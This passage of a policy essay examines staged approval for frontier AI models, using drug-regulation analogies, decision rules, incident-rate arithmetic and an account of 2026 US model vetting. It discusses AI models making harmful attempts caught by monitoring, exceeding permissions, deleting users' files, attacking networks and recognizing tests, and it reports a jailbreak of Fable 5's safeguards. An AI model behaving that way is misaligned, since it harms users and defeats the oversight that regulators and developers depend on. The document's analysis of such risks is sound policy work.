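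Machine learning research has the same difficulty with irreversible mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that learning by trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) observes that nearly all learning theory assumes a system can recover from any error. Both propose that the system ask a human for help instead of trying a dangerous action. A regulator could similarly require human approval for irreversible actions. That would help against a model's mistakes but not against a malicious user, who would approve the action.

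### Harms nobody has listed

All these examples start with a harm that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them, from radical uncertainty, in which they can't list them all. More capable AI models may make harm possible in ways that nobody has thought of.

Past disasters are a poor guide to how bad the next could be. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. But they also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule, and that a regulator should consider how people would respond to a danger as well as the danger itself.

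The regulator can estimate part of what its list leaves out. Suppose a trial produces 200 incident reports, and 12 of them each describe a kind of incident that no other report describes. A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a chance of about 12/200, or 6 percent, that the next incident will be of a new kind. Participants would need to report anything unexpected, not only what appears on a form. Even then, the estimate covers only incidents that can happen under the trial's conditions.

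### What staging still buys

Supporters of staging can reply that it still provides time and information and reduces the initial exposure. The extra time helps if somebody uses it, for instance to repair software or add safeguards.

Information can help even against a single catastrophe, if failed attempts come first. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers a developer that withdraws its models as soon as it catches an attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If each attempt succeeds with probability u, and fails and gets caught with probability v, and attempts continue until one or the other happens, the chance of catastrophe is

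u / (u + v).

If 1 percent of harmful attempts succeed and the developer catches another 50 percent, the chance that one succeeds before any is caught is about 2 percent. If a more skilled model succeeds 40 percent of the time and the developer catches only 30 percent of attempts, that chance is 57 percent. Monitoring is therefore most likely to give a warning before a success when models are still unskilled and the monitoring works well. It helps least against a theft or an attack that succeeds the first time, when the earlier gates have to provide the main protection.

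A regulator can learn more from each stage by widening a model's permissions one at a time. Carlsmith notes that each step to more dangerous opportunities carries a new risk, but that success at one step is meaningful evidence about the approach.

Each column in the table is a decision to let the developer go ahead, so the last column includes evidence from the limited release. A dash means little useful evidence would be available at that gate.

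| Harm | Training plan | Internal use | Limited release | General deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated errors | — | — | Comparison with the errors of widely used models | The same comparison on participants' real tasks |
| Market and labor effects | — | — | — | Results from a whole region or industry |
| Many agents interacting | — | Long simulations with many copies | Simulations with other companies' agents | Records of agents that met during the trial |
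| Delayed harm | — | — | — | Participants' results, if the trial outlasts the delay |
| Attackers who wait | — | — | Paid attacks on the planned safeguards | Paid attacks on the exact public version |
| Abilities added later | — | Tests of fine-tuned copies with the best tools | The same tests with tools users could add | Participants' own modifications on the developer's servers |
| Conduct that depends on opportunity | — | Simulated opportunities | More realistic simulations | Conduct as the trial widens permissions |
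| Single catastrophe | Site security and stopping conditions | Capability tests and tests of isolation | Safeguard tests and the safety case | Failed attempts during the trial |
| Unlisted harm | — | Unexpected behavior in tests | Open-ended attacks by outside experts | Reports of anything unexpected |

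## General deployment, follow-up studies and withdrawal

Approval for general deployment would let a developer offer its model to anyone before the regulator could observe harms that appear only after wide adoption or several years. The regulator could attach conditions to the approval, require further studies and reverse its decision if the results were bad. This would work only if developers carried out the studies and could still withdraw the model.

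### Conditions on the approval

In *Certified Safe*, each approval covers a specified environment. For a model at Level 3 on the earlier cyber scale, the conditions might be:

- *Permitted uses.* Anyone may use the model on the developer's servers for writing, research and ordinary programming. Only vetted defenders may use it to write exploits. Publishing the weights needs a separate approval.
- *Safeguards.* The classifiers and identity checks stay on for every customer. The developer may replace one only if the new version does at least as well in the same tests.
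- *Monitoring.* The developer looks for misuse and unauthorized actions, and keeps its logs for a year.
- *Incident reports.* The developer reports serious incidents within 24 hours and near misses every month, along with the amount of use.
- *Required studies.* Each study has a starting date, a due date and a stated penalty for missing it.

Many people will use the model through another company's product, and that company may add its own safeguards and monitoring. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators may therefore want to approve some of these companies' decisions too. It would be simpler to require the developer to pass the conditions on to these companies by contract, but the developer would then have to discipline its own customers.

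### Four tools from drug regulation

The FDA can require follow-up studies to investigate a serious risk, to test a drug in children or to confirm a benefit that the original trials only suggested. It can also require them for drugs that it approved on animal data because human trials would be unethical or impossible. Researchers can't infect volunteers with anthrax to test a treatment, for example, so the study has to wait for a real emergency. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, published in April 2026, counts 18 open studies of this kind, of which 14 had not begun by September 2024. Similarly, the most informative test of safeguards against an AI-assisted biological attack would be a real attack, so a regulator may never get that evidence and shouldn't approve a model on the expectation that it will.

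The FDA learns about side effects partly from reports by doctors, insurers and drug companies. It also searches electronic health records for reactions that a drug may have caused. The AI Now Institute calls these passive and active surveillance. For AI, users and outside researchers could report incidents, and the developer could search its logs for harm that nobody had reported.

Restricted distribution lets a dangerous drug reach the patients who need it. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide, which it had once refused, for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. The verification programs for advanced cyber functions follow a similar principle, but they are easier to evade because a vetted user who shares an account can give a stranger full use of the function, whereas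 a patient can give away only the pills the pharmacy supplied.

Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts an indirect measure of benefit, called a surrogate endpoint, and the company confirms the benefit later. For a cancer drug, the measure might be whether tumors shrink, which doctors can observe long before they know whether patients live longer.

Almost all the evidence for a frontier model would be indirect in this way. For example, the time experts need to break a safeguard stands in for the number of real attacks it prevents. A confirmatory study could compare that time, across many models, with the misuse that developers later find. If models that took longer to break were misused at least as much, the regulator should give the measure less weight.

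### How often drug companies finish their studies

*Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) examined the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years after approval, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 follow-up commitments (31 percent).

Newer figures for required studies are only slightly better. Of the 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled 35 percent by September 2024, and 24 percent were behind schedule. The agency had released companies from another 20 percent, for instance because a study was no longer feasible or the company had withdrawn the drug. Companies had fulfilled 69 of the 100 studies that they agreed to that year without being legally required to, though those studies may have been easier.

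*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, July 2026) reports a more favorable result, with companies completing 76 of 88 follow-up trials, or 86 percent. The trials concerned only 59 of the 370 drugs in the sample. *New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a review of earlier research, found that most new drugs have at least one follow-up obligation. The 88 trials therefore probably leave out many studies. The review also found that companies never completed more than two-thirds of either required or agreed studies.

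Studies in children show how long the delays can last. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers 222 studies due by the end of 2024. Companies had completed 55 percent of them, and only 24 percent by the original deadline. When a study led the FDA to approve a drug for children, the new label came an average of 5.7 years after the original approval, compared with 8.3 years for labels that reported a lack of safety or benefit. Companies have less reason to report bad news quickly, but public data don't show whether that caused the difference.

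The delays matter because the studies are often useful. The US health department's inspector general found that about half of the required studies that companies fulfilled in fiscal year 2014 led to label changes or other safety measures.

Accelerated approval has had similar problems. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* covers approvals from 2012 to 2021 and finds that 54 of 100 confirmatory trials that companies had completed or should have completed were late. The researchers wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", according to HCPLive. Congress has since given the FDA more power to ensure that a confirmatory trial is under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. In September 2024, 19 of the 113 open requirements for such trials were behind schedule. This lower share is encouraging, though it isn't directly comparable with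 the earlier figure because it leaves out trials that had already ended.

Starting follow-up trials early seems to help companies complete them. In *Characteristics, clinical evidence and implementation effects of conditional approvals for drugs*, a study of Chinese approvals, completed trials were more likely than unfinished ones to have begun before the company applied for approval. This may be partly because the completed trials had more time to finish.

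AI developers would have to work much faster than drug companies. The median time allowed for the American confirmatory trials was 3.5 years. For European cancer drugs with conditional approval, the last required evidence was due a median of 3.95 years after approval, according to *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A study that begins after general deployment could easily outlast the model, so it should begin during the limited release and continue through later versions. Researchers would record which version each participant used, and the study requirement would still apply after the developer replaced the model.

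Frequent new versions also give the regulator leverage, because the developer will soon need another approval. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power drops considerably once a drug is on the market. An AI regulator could refuse to review a developer's next model if a required study is overdue without good reason.

### Why incident reports need a count of use

Incident reports, like incidents in a trial, mean little without the amount of use. To estimate a rate, the regulator needs the exposure E and the share s of incidents that people report:

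rate = reports / (E × s).

Suppose two models can run code on users' computers, and the regulator receives reports that they have deleted files without permission.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a month | 60 | 15 |
| Sessions in which the model could delete files | 300 million | 15 million |
| Reports per million such sessions | 0.2 | 1 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 50% |
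| Estimated incidents per million such sessions | 2 | 2 |

Model A looks four times as dangerous as Model B by number of reports, but Model B looks five times as dangerous as Model A by reports per session. After correction for unreported incidents, the two models are equally dangerous.

The developer can estimate s by searching a random sample of its logs for deleted files and checking how many of the affected users complained. The estimate will be poor if deletions are very rare or hard to recognize. The regulator should expect s to change, since people may report more incidents after a widely publicized one.

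To make such calculations possible, developers would have to disclose:

- the number of sessions, users and hours of use each week, for each version of the model;
- how many of those sessions gave the model each important permission, such as running code or making payments;
- separate counts for the public, business customers and vetted users;
- the date of every change to the model or its safeguards;
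- how many incidents users reported, and how many the developer found itself.

Carpenter and Ezell explain that the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because the product and the experiences are similar enough. Counts that combine several versions of a model, or that combine chats and automated work, would not meet that condition.

None of these counts reveals what anyone wrote to the model. Developers may still consider them trade secrets, so the regulator could receive the exact numbers in confidence and publish only the rates. Business customers that run the model on their own servers would have to supply counts too. Nobody can supply counts for weights that anyone can download, because one download might lead to no use or to millions of sessions.

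Even an accurate rate of harm doesn't prove that the model caused it. For harms that also occur without the model, such as mental health crises, the regulator needs a comparison group, as with Vioxx.

### What a developer can take back

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But this doesn't undo what the model has already done. If it has written faulty code for thousands of companies, someone still has to find the faults.

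Withdrawing a hosted model is more disruptive when customers have built it into their own systems. A hospital that uses one to sort urgent messages can't safely lose it overnight. The regulator could require important customers to keep a tested fallback. It could also require the developer to keep the previous approved version available for several months, though this helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault.

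A regulator can't recall published model weights. It can order websites to remove the files and forbid companies to use them, and many companies would obey, but criminals who already have copies would not. A recalled drug eventually runs out or expires, whereas people can copy a model's weights indefinitely.

The longer a harmful model stays in use, the stronger the evidence should be before its release. Suppose people use a certain function a million times a week, and the regulator will accept at most 10 harmful events on average before use stops. If use continues for w weeks, the rule of three gives the number of clean sessions, n, that the regulator needs first:

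n = 3 × 1,000,000 × w / 10 = 300,000 × w.

In this example, the developer of a hosted model takes four weeks to notice the harm, and people use the published weights for three years.

| Form of release | Time until use stops | Clean sessions needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 4 weeks and 1 day | 1.2 million |
| Hosted, and built into customers' systems | 12 weeks, including 8 to replace the model | 3.6 million |
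| Published weights | 3 years | 47 million |

Publishing the weights requires about 38 times as much evidence as hosting the model. This figure understates the evidence needed for published weights, because it assumes that the trial resembles later use. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so trial sessions without incidents while the safeguards are on reveal little about what a modified copy would do. If a single event would be a catastrophe, being able to switch off the model afterwards does not justify accepting weaker evidence for either form of release.

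Supporters of open weights can reply that the inability to withdraw a released model also protects users. A hospital with its own copy doesn't depend on a company or government to keep its systems running, and researchers can study the model without permission. Supporters can also argue that refusing to approve a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally capable one.

The last argument is strong when the two models are equivalent. But a regulator that accepts it should be especially strict with the first model to reach a dangerous level, since releasing that model weakens the case for refusing any later one. A developer could also host the model first and publish its weights once the hosted version has a track record. That record would provide evidence about accidents and ordinary errors, but assessing misuse would require tests on modified copies.

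### Returning a model to an earlier stage

Cancelling an approval takes the model away from every user, even though the fault may affect only one function. A regulator with no milder option may hesitate to act. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a framework for responding to dangers that emerge after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarizes the possible responses: restricting particular users, limiting how often they can use the model, removing features, prohibiting certain uses and shutting the model down. Developers can combine these measures, but need to decide in advance what will trigger them.

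In a staged system, a regulator could use the same measures to return part of an approval to an earlier gate.

| New evidence | Narrower approval | What would restore the approval |
|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak defeats the cyber classifier | Only vetted defenders may use the cyber functions | A new classifier passes the safeguard tests |
| The model exceeds its permissions in customers' systems | Running code returns to limited release, and ordinary chat continues | New conduct tests, then an agreed amount of clean use |
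| The developer misses the due date for a required study without good reason | The function under study returns to limited release | The regulator accepts the finished study |
| The model attacks an outside network and nobody can explain why | Internal use only, in isolation | The regulator accepts a new safety case |

After a drug approval, a company can keep selling its product while a follow-up study is late, unless the FDA acts. Under the third row, an AI developer with a late study would automatically lose access to part of its market and would have to finish the study to regain it. The regulator should still be able to extend the deadline for a good reason, such as too few participants, because developers might otherwise rush out poor studies.

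Developers could narrow access without waiting for an order, but O'Brien and colleagues say that harm to the company and coordination problems discourage them from doing so. If only one company removes a popular feature, it may lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same fault. A regulator could test the competitors' models for that fault and restrict all of them at once.

Fast action also increases the risk of mistakes. An emergency order could expire after 14 days unless the regulator published its reasons and gave the developer a chance to answer them. Meanwhile, customers could keep using the unaffected functions or return to the previous version. A regulator might also choose a mild restriction to avoid the anger that a shutdown would cause. Written triggers make that harder, because outsiders can check whether the evidence justified a stronger response.

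## Deciding when the evidence is enough, and the cost of delay

Even after every test and trial, some chance will remain that a model is dangerous. At each gate the regulator has to decide whether that chance is small enough. It can err by approving a dangerous model, or by refusing or delaying a safe one. A stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

### A rule for approving a model

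Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. Let B be the benefit of releasing the model if it is safe, and L the loss from releasing it if it is dangerous, both compared with refusing. On average, approval is better than refusal when

(1 − p) × B > p × L,

which is the same as

p < B / (B + L).

If L equals B, the regulator should approve any model that is more likely to be safe than dangerous. If L is 1,000 times B, it should approve a model only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 0.1 percent.

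Take B = 1 and L = 1,000, and suppose that 1 percent of the models that reach this gate are dangerous. Without further evidence, the regulator should refuse them all, because 1 percent is ten times the limit of 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a test that safe models always pass. If it catches 80 percent of the dangerous models, then out of 1,000 models, 2 dangerous and 990 safe ones pass. A model that passes still has a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous, so the regulator should refuse it. If the test catches 95 percent, that chance falls to 0.05 percent, and the regulator can approve the model. The test has to catch about 90 percent of dangerous models for a pass to justify approval.

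Real tests also fail some safe models. If the better test fails 10 percent of safe models, then out of 1,000 applications it will stop nine or ten dangerous models and 99 safe ones. Each refusal is still correct on the evidence, because a model that fails has about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. When the stakes are this high, most of the models a regulator refuses will be safe, even if it does its job well.

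The rule depends on accurate values for B and L, and people will disagree far more about L than about the test results. Someone who thinks the loss would be 100 times the benefit would approve after either test, while someone who puts it at 100,000 times would refuse after both. B is easy to exaggerate because it includes only the new model's improvement over what people already use, for as long as they would otherwise have to wait. A regulator should publish its values for B and L before it sees the results, so that nobody can choose them to fit a decision.

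### How approval affects testing

The developer produces and pays for most of the evidence, so the regulator's standard influences how much evidence there will be. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that researches a product gradually and a regulator that decides whether to approve it. The product is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. The firm pays for the research, everyone sees the results, and the firm earns the same from approval either way. Approval is irreversible. The regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting when the probability that the product is good equals L/(B + L), which is the rule above stated in reverse.

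What happens next depends on the regulator's powers:

- If the firm can apply only once and the regulator must answer yes or no, the firm stops its research as soon as the evidence reaches the limit. The regulator gains nothing on average from approving such a product, since at the limit approval and refusal are worth the same.
- If the regulator can keep asking for more evidence, it will demand more. But the firm will also give up sooner after poor early results, because approval has become more expensive to win, and some good products will never reach the market.
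- If the regulator commits to a standard before the research begins, it does best to ask for somewhat less than it would otherwise demand at the end. The firm then persists for longer, and both sides are better off.

This supports writing the certification basis before the final tests. But Henry and Ottaviani also found a result that favors the critics of approval. If research were free and delay harmless, a regulator that commits to a standard would produce the best possible outcome for society. When research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society may do better by giving the firm more control, because a regulator that ignores the firm's costs and profits asks for too much evidence. The firm's profits probably matter less when the possible loss is thousands of times larger.

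The assumption that everyone sees the results fits AI badly. A developer can run tests privately, and *Certified Safe* warns that some applicants may not want to report bad results honestly. Henry and Ottaviani find that private research leads to the same outcome as public research if the firm can prove what it found and the regulator knows how long the research lasted. For AI, meeting these conditions would require a complete log of test runs, including unfavorable ones.

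*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does from the start. The firm can run up to two public experiments, each of which succeeds or fails, and then apply for approval or withdraw. Experiments and applications cost money, and the regulator demands higher quality than the firm would. The regulator can discourage the worst products but can't distinguish those just below its standard from those just above, so it approves some bad products and rejects some good ones. After short testing, bad approvals are more likely for firms that can test cheaply, which are usually the large ones. After long testing, they are more likely for firms with higher testing costs.

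Carpenter and Ting compared these predictions with FDA decisions. They treated serious label changes and withdrawals in other countries as signs of a bad approval. Among large firms' drugs with long development times, those from more experienced firms had fewer such problems, as predicted. The evidence about short testing is much weaker, because the only clear result came from a group of 18 drugs.

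### Learning by waiting or by using

A regulator that waits may learn more about the risks, but how much depends on where the knowledge comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider a technology that raises productivity across many sectors and might cause damage. Society learns about the damage as time passes, and firms ignore part of the damage when they decide whether to adopt the technology. In their model, the best policy is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but usually isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favor a tax on machine learning combined with limits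 in particular sectors.

Their case for delay depends on society learning about the harm without using the technology more. In a 2024 paper, which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles summarize in their own work on AI regulation, the economist Joshua Gans assumes instead that people learn about the harm by using the technology. Faster adoption can then be the better policy if society can reverse it. Gans has also argued that in many situations, rules that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than prior restrictions.

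Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Developers learned about GPT-4o's flattery from its users, but they should not rely on users to discover that a model can help someone make biological weapons.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to analyzing staged approval itself. A single developer can release an AI system to everyone or try it on some users first, and then expand or withdraw it. The chance that a trial with μ users reveals the risk is

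(μ/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that would settle the question, and α is less than 1, so the first users reveal the most. With κ at a million and α at 0.5, a trial of 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of revealing the risk and a trial of 250,000 has a 50 percent chance.

If the developer is at least as optimistic as society about the harm, and only the developer knows how optimistic it is, liability fails because an optimistic developer underestimates the damages it will have to pay. A tax adjusted to the developer's beliefs also fails, because developers can lower it by pretending to be pessimistic. The best outcome in this case comes from limiting the size of the trial and then having officials decide based on its results. If the first release is irreversible, the trial loses its value, and the regulator should compare expected benefit with expected harm instead.

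This unreviewed preprint gives staged approval its strongest theoretical support, but its conclusion has changed with its assumptions. In the first version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, and that cheap testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. In a later revision, Guerreiro and colleagues combined testing with approval but didn't claim that this was efficient. The 2026 version also judges outcomes by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy will enforce the regulator's mistake.

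### The case against approval

Critics of the FDA often cite the late introduction of beta blockers, drugs that reduce strain on the heart. According to Carpenter and Ting, the physician William Wardell estimated that the delay of one of them, alprenolol, led to more than 10,000 deaths a year in the United States. Carpenter and Ting find the claim plausible, but add that it had no rigorous statistical method behind it and that they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted it. They also mention a disputed FDA memorandum suggesting that Vioxx, a painkiller the FDA had approved, caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Delaying alprenolol and approving Vioxx may each have killed many people, but neither estimate can show whether the FDA is too strict or too lenient overall.

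*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which appeared after Kevin Hassett's remark in May 2026, argues against applying the FDA's approach to AI. It recalls the AIDS patients and activists who protested outside the agency in 1988 for access to experimental treatments, and the slow approval of COVID tests early in the pandemic. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for a drug's unexpected effects but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. It cites thousands of deaths a year from delays to beta blockers without explaining the basis for the figure.

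The argument about blame doesn't depend on that figure. In the earlier example, an official who gets all the blame for a disaster but credit for only a tenth of the benefit will act as if B were 0.1. The limit falls to 0.01 percent, so the official refuses a model that passes the better test, even though society would gain from its release. An official who is too close to the industry may make the opposite mistake. If that official counts only a tenth of the loss, the limit rises to about 1 percent, and passing the weaker test is enough for approval.

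Such closeness is part of what critics call regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss describe the concern that firms which capture a regulator can use state power to keep competitors out. Approval can also protect large companies without capture, because they can afford lawyers and long delays that would ruin a start-up. In Carpenter and Ting's game-theoretic model, large and small firms fare differently even though the regulator favors neither. More approvals for large developers would therefore not prove capture, but the effect on small competitors could be just as bad.

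Supporters can answer some of these objections through the system's design. An entry test can exempt most small developers, and published standards make favoritism easier to detect. The regulator could also make the people who lose from delay more visible by reporting how long safe models waited and estimating the resulting losses.

They can also dispute the comparison of timescales. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model lasts. But the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, and the FDA aims to finish its final review of most standard drugs in about ten months. Much of the remaining time goes to laboratory work and clinical trials. The FDA's requirements lengthen the trials, but companies would need to do some of this work anyway.

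The positive argument for approval is that it improves testing and gives people a reason to trust the product. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 draft, Carpenter notes that the FDA's standards of review developed alongside the science of drug testing. He thinks the value of the extra experiments that approval leads firms to run depends partly on how much they benefit the public as well as the firm. For example, a test method that one AI developer pays for could help every later evaluation.

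The evidence on trust is thinner. In 1905, before the first federal drug law, the American Medical Association set up a council that checked what medicines contained and published a list of those it approved, according to Henry and Ottaviani. Doctors evidently wanted an independent judgment of medicines they couldn't assess on their own. A hospital buying an AI model is in a similar position. But the council was a private body, so its history supports independent testing more than a government veto.

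Legislators also face a choice between two errors when they decide whether to create an approval system at all. *Radical Optionality* observes that a government may lock in bad rules if it acts too early and lose its chance to govern the technology if it acts too late. Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so a government could try parts of the system before committing to all of it.

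### What a delay costs

Suppose the length of the tasks leading models can complete doubles every four months, which is between METR's two doubling times of 89 and 196 days. During a review of t months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(t/4). The table shows the factor for each of the three doubling times.

| Length of review | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
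|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 45 days | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Ten months | 11 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

These factors describe the gap between the models that developers have and those that everyone else may use. They don't measure the lost benefit directly, because if every developer waits equally long and keeps training new models in the meantime, the public gets each model later but progress continues at the same rate. The gap is small after a 30-day review. With ten-month reviews, developers could privately use models that complete tasks almost six times as long as those public models can complete, and they would have less reason to release anything.

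Evidence gathered early in a long review also goes out of date. Experts who tested the safeguards in the first month would have used far weaker attack tools than those available in the tenth.

The regulator should keep testing as long as another round prevents more expected loss than the delay causes. In the earlier example, B = 1 and L = 1,000. We now also assume that a model's benefit accumulates evenly over a useful life of 12 months, and that each round of tests takes 30 days and catches 80 percent of the remaining dangerous models.

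| Rounds passed | Probability of danger | Expected loss | Benefit lost to delay | Net value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 0 | −9.0 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0 | 0.08 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Three rounds of testing are best, because the drawbacks of a fourth slightly outweigh its benefits. The calculation assumes that each round can catch what earlier rounds missed. That may not hold for a model that recognizes the tests, so the regulator would do better to demand a different kind of evidence or refuse approval.

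For a model whose possible loss is only ten times its benefit, the first round would prevent an expected loss of 0.08, about the same as the loss from the delay. Routine updates and weaker models therefore don't justify a 30-day wait.

### Deadlines and access for defenders

Review deadlines should depend on what is at stake. A regulator could allow a few days for an update that leaves a model's dangerous abilities unchanged, and 30 to 90 days for a model that reaches a new capability level. The review period would start when the application is complete, and most of the tests would already have been done during training. A ten-month review would be hard to justify unless the model were so dangerous that the regulator would otherwise refuse it.

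The law also has to specify what happens when the agency misses a deadline. If the model is approved automatically, an understaffed agency may let a dangerous one through by accident. If it is refused automatically, the agency has little reason to hurry. Automatic approval seems reasonable where the possible loss is small. For models at the highest levels, the agency could get one short extension if it states publicly what evidence is missing.

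The FDA's experience suggests that more money for reviewers can shorten review times. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency agreed to hire 600 more examiners. It aimed, by 1997, to review 90 percent of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90 percent of priority drugs within six. Review times fell appreciably, according to Carpenter and Ting, but the time companies spent on trials did not. They found no consistent change in the rate of bad approvals across several groups of drugs. Companies had good reason to pay, since the FDA estimated that each additional month on the market could earn them an average of $10 million per drug.

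Defenders of computer networks lose the most from waiting for a model to be approved. In spring 2026, Anthropic expected competitors to match Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A 30-day review would have used up between a twelfth and a sixth of that time, and a ten-month review most or all of it. Attackers who steal a model, or use one from a country that doesn't require review, don't have to wait.

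The regulator can apply the decision rule to defenders separately. If vetted defenders would get 0.3 of the total benefit, and vetting and monitoring reduce the possible loss from 1,000 to 50, the limit for this group is 0.3/50.3, or about 0.6 percent. A model that has passed only the first round of tests, with a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous, could therefore go to defenders while the regulator continues its review for the public. Even *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts early access for cyber defenders. The argument for early access is weaker if the main danger is theft of the weights, because vetting users does little to reduce that loss.

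## The United States' vetting of model releases in 2026

In June 2026, the US government twice restricted access to a new frontier model. Congress had passed no law requiring approval, and an executive order that President Trump signed that month ruled out mandatory licensing. For a few weeks, the government restricted access without published rules for how developers could get its approval.

### The executive order of June 2

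Interest in vetting grew in April, when Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

On May 4, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering forming a group of officials and executives to design a review of new models. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other offices would oversee the reviews, but a bad result would not necessarily block a release. The next day, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements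 with Anthropic and OpenAI.

On May 6, Kevin Hassett compared the planned process to drug approval. Bloomberg Law quotes him as promising "a clear roadmap to everybody", but the industry and others in the White House resisted his idea. Trump was due to sign an order in front of technology executives on May 21, but he canceled the event because he disliked the text. Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that he feared it would weaken the US lead over China. A leaked draft had given the government 90 days of early access to new models. The order he signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days.

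The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up:

- a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models";
- a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to such a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners;
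- a way for the government and the developer to choose those partners together.

The order also states that nothing in this section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order places its review in the 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners. It provides for no second review before general deployment and sets no consequence for a bad result. The framework covers models only on the basis of their cyber capabilities, so it would exclude one that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CSIS expected little practical change, because the largest developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

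### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a government directive to cut off access for every foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the directive under national security export controls and that it covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

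The government didn't publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used them this broadly. The Department of War had named Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out.

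In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The concern came from the Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic described the results as a few minor, already known flaws. Its fuller account on June 30 added that Fable 5 had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all produced the same demonstration.

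If that is right, the suspension denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

The models came back in steps. On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Two things had changed:

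- *The safeguards.* Anthropic had added the classifier that blocked Amazon's method, which also stopped more harmless programming requests.
- *Anthropic's commitments.* The company promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and computing power for research.

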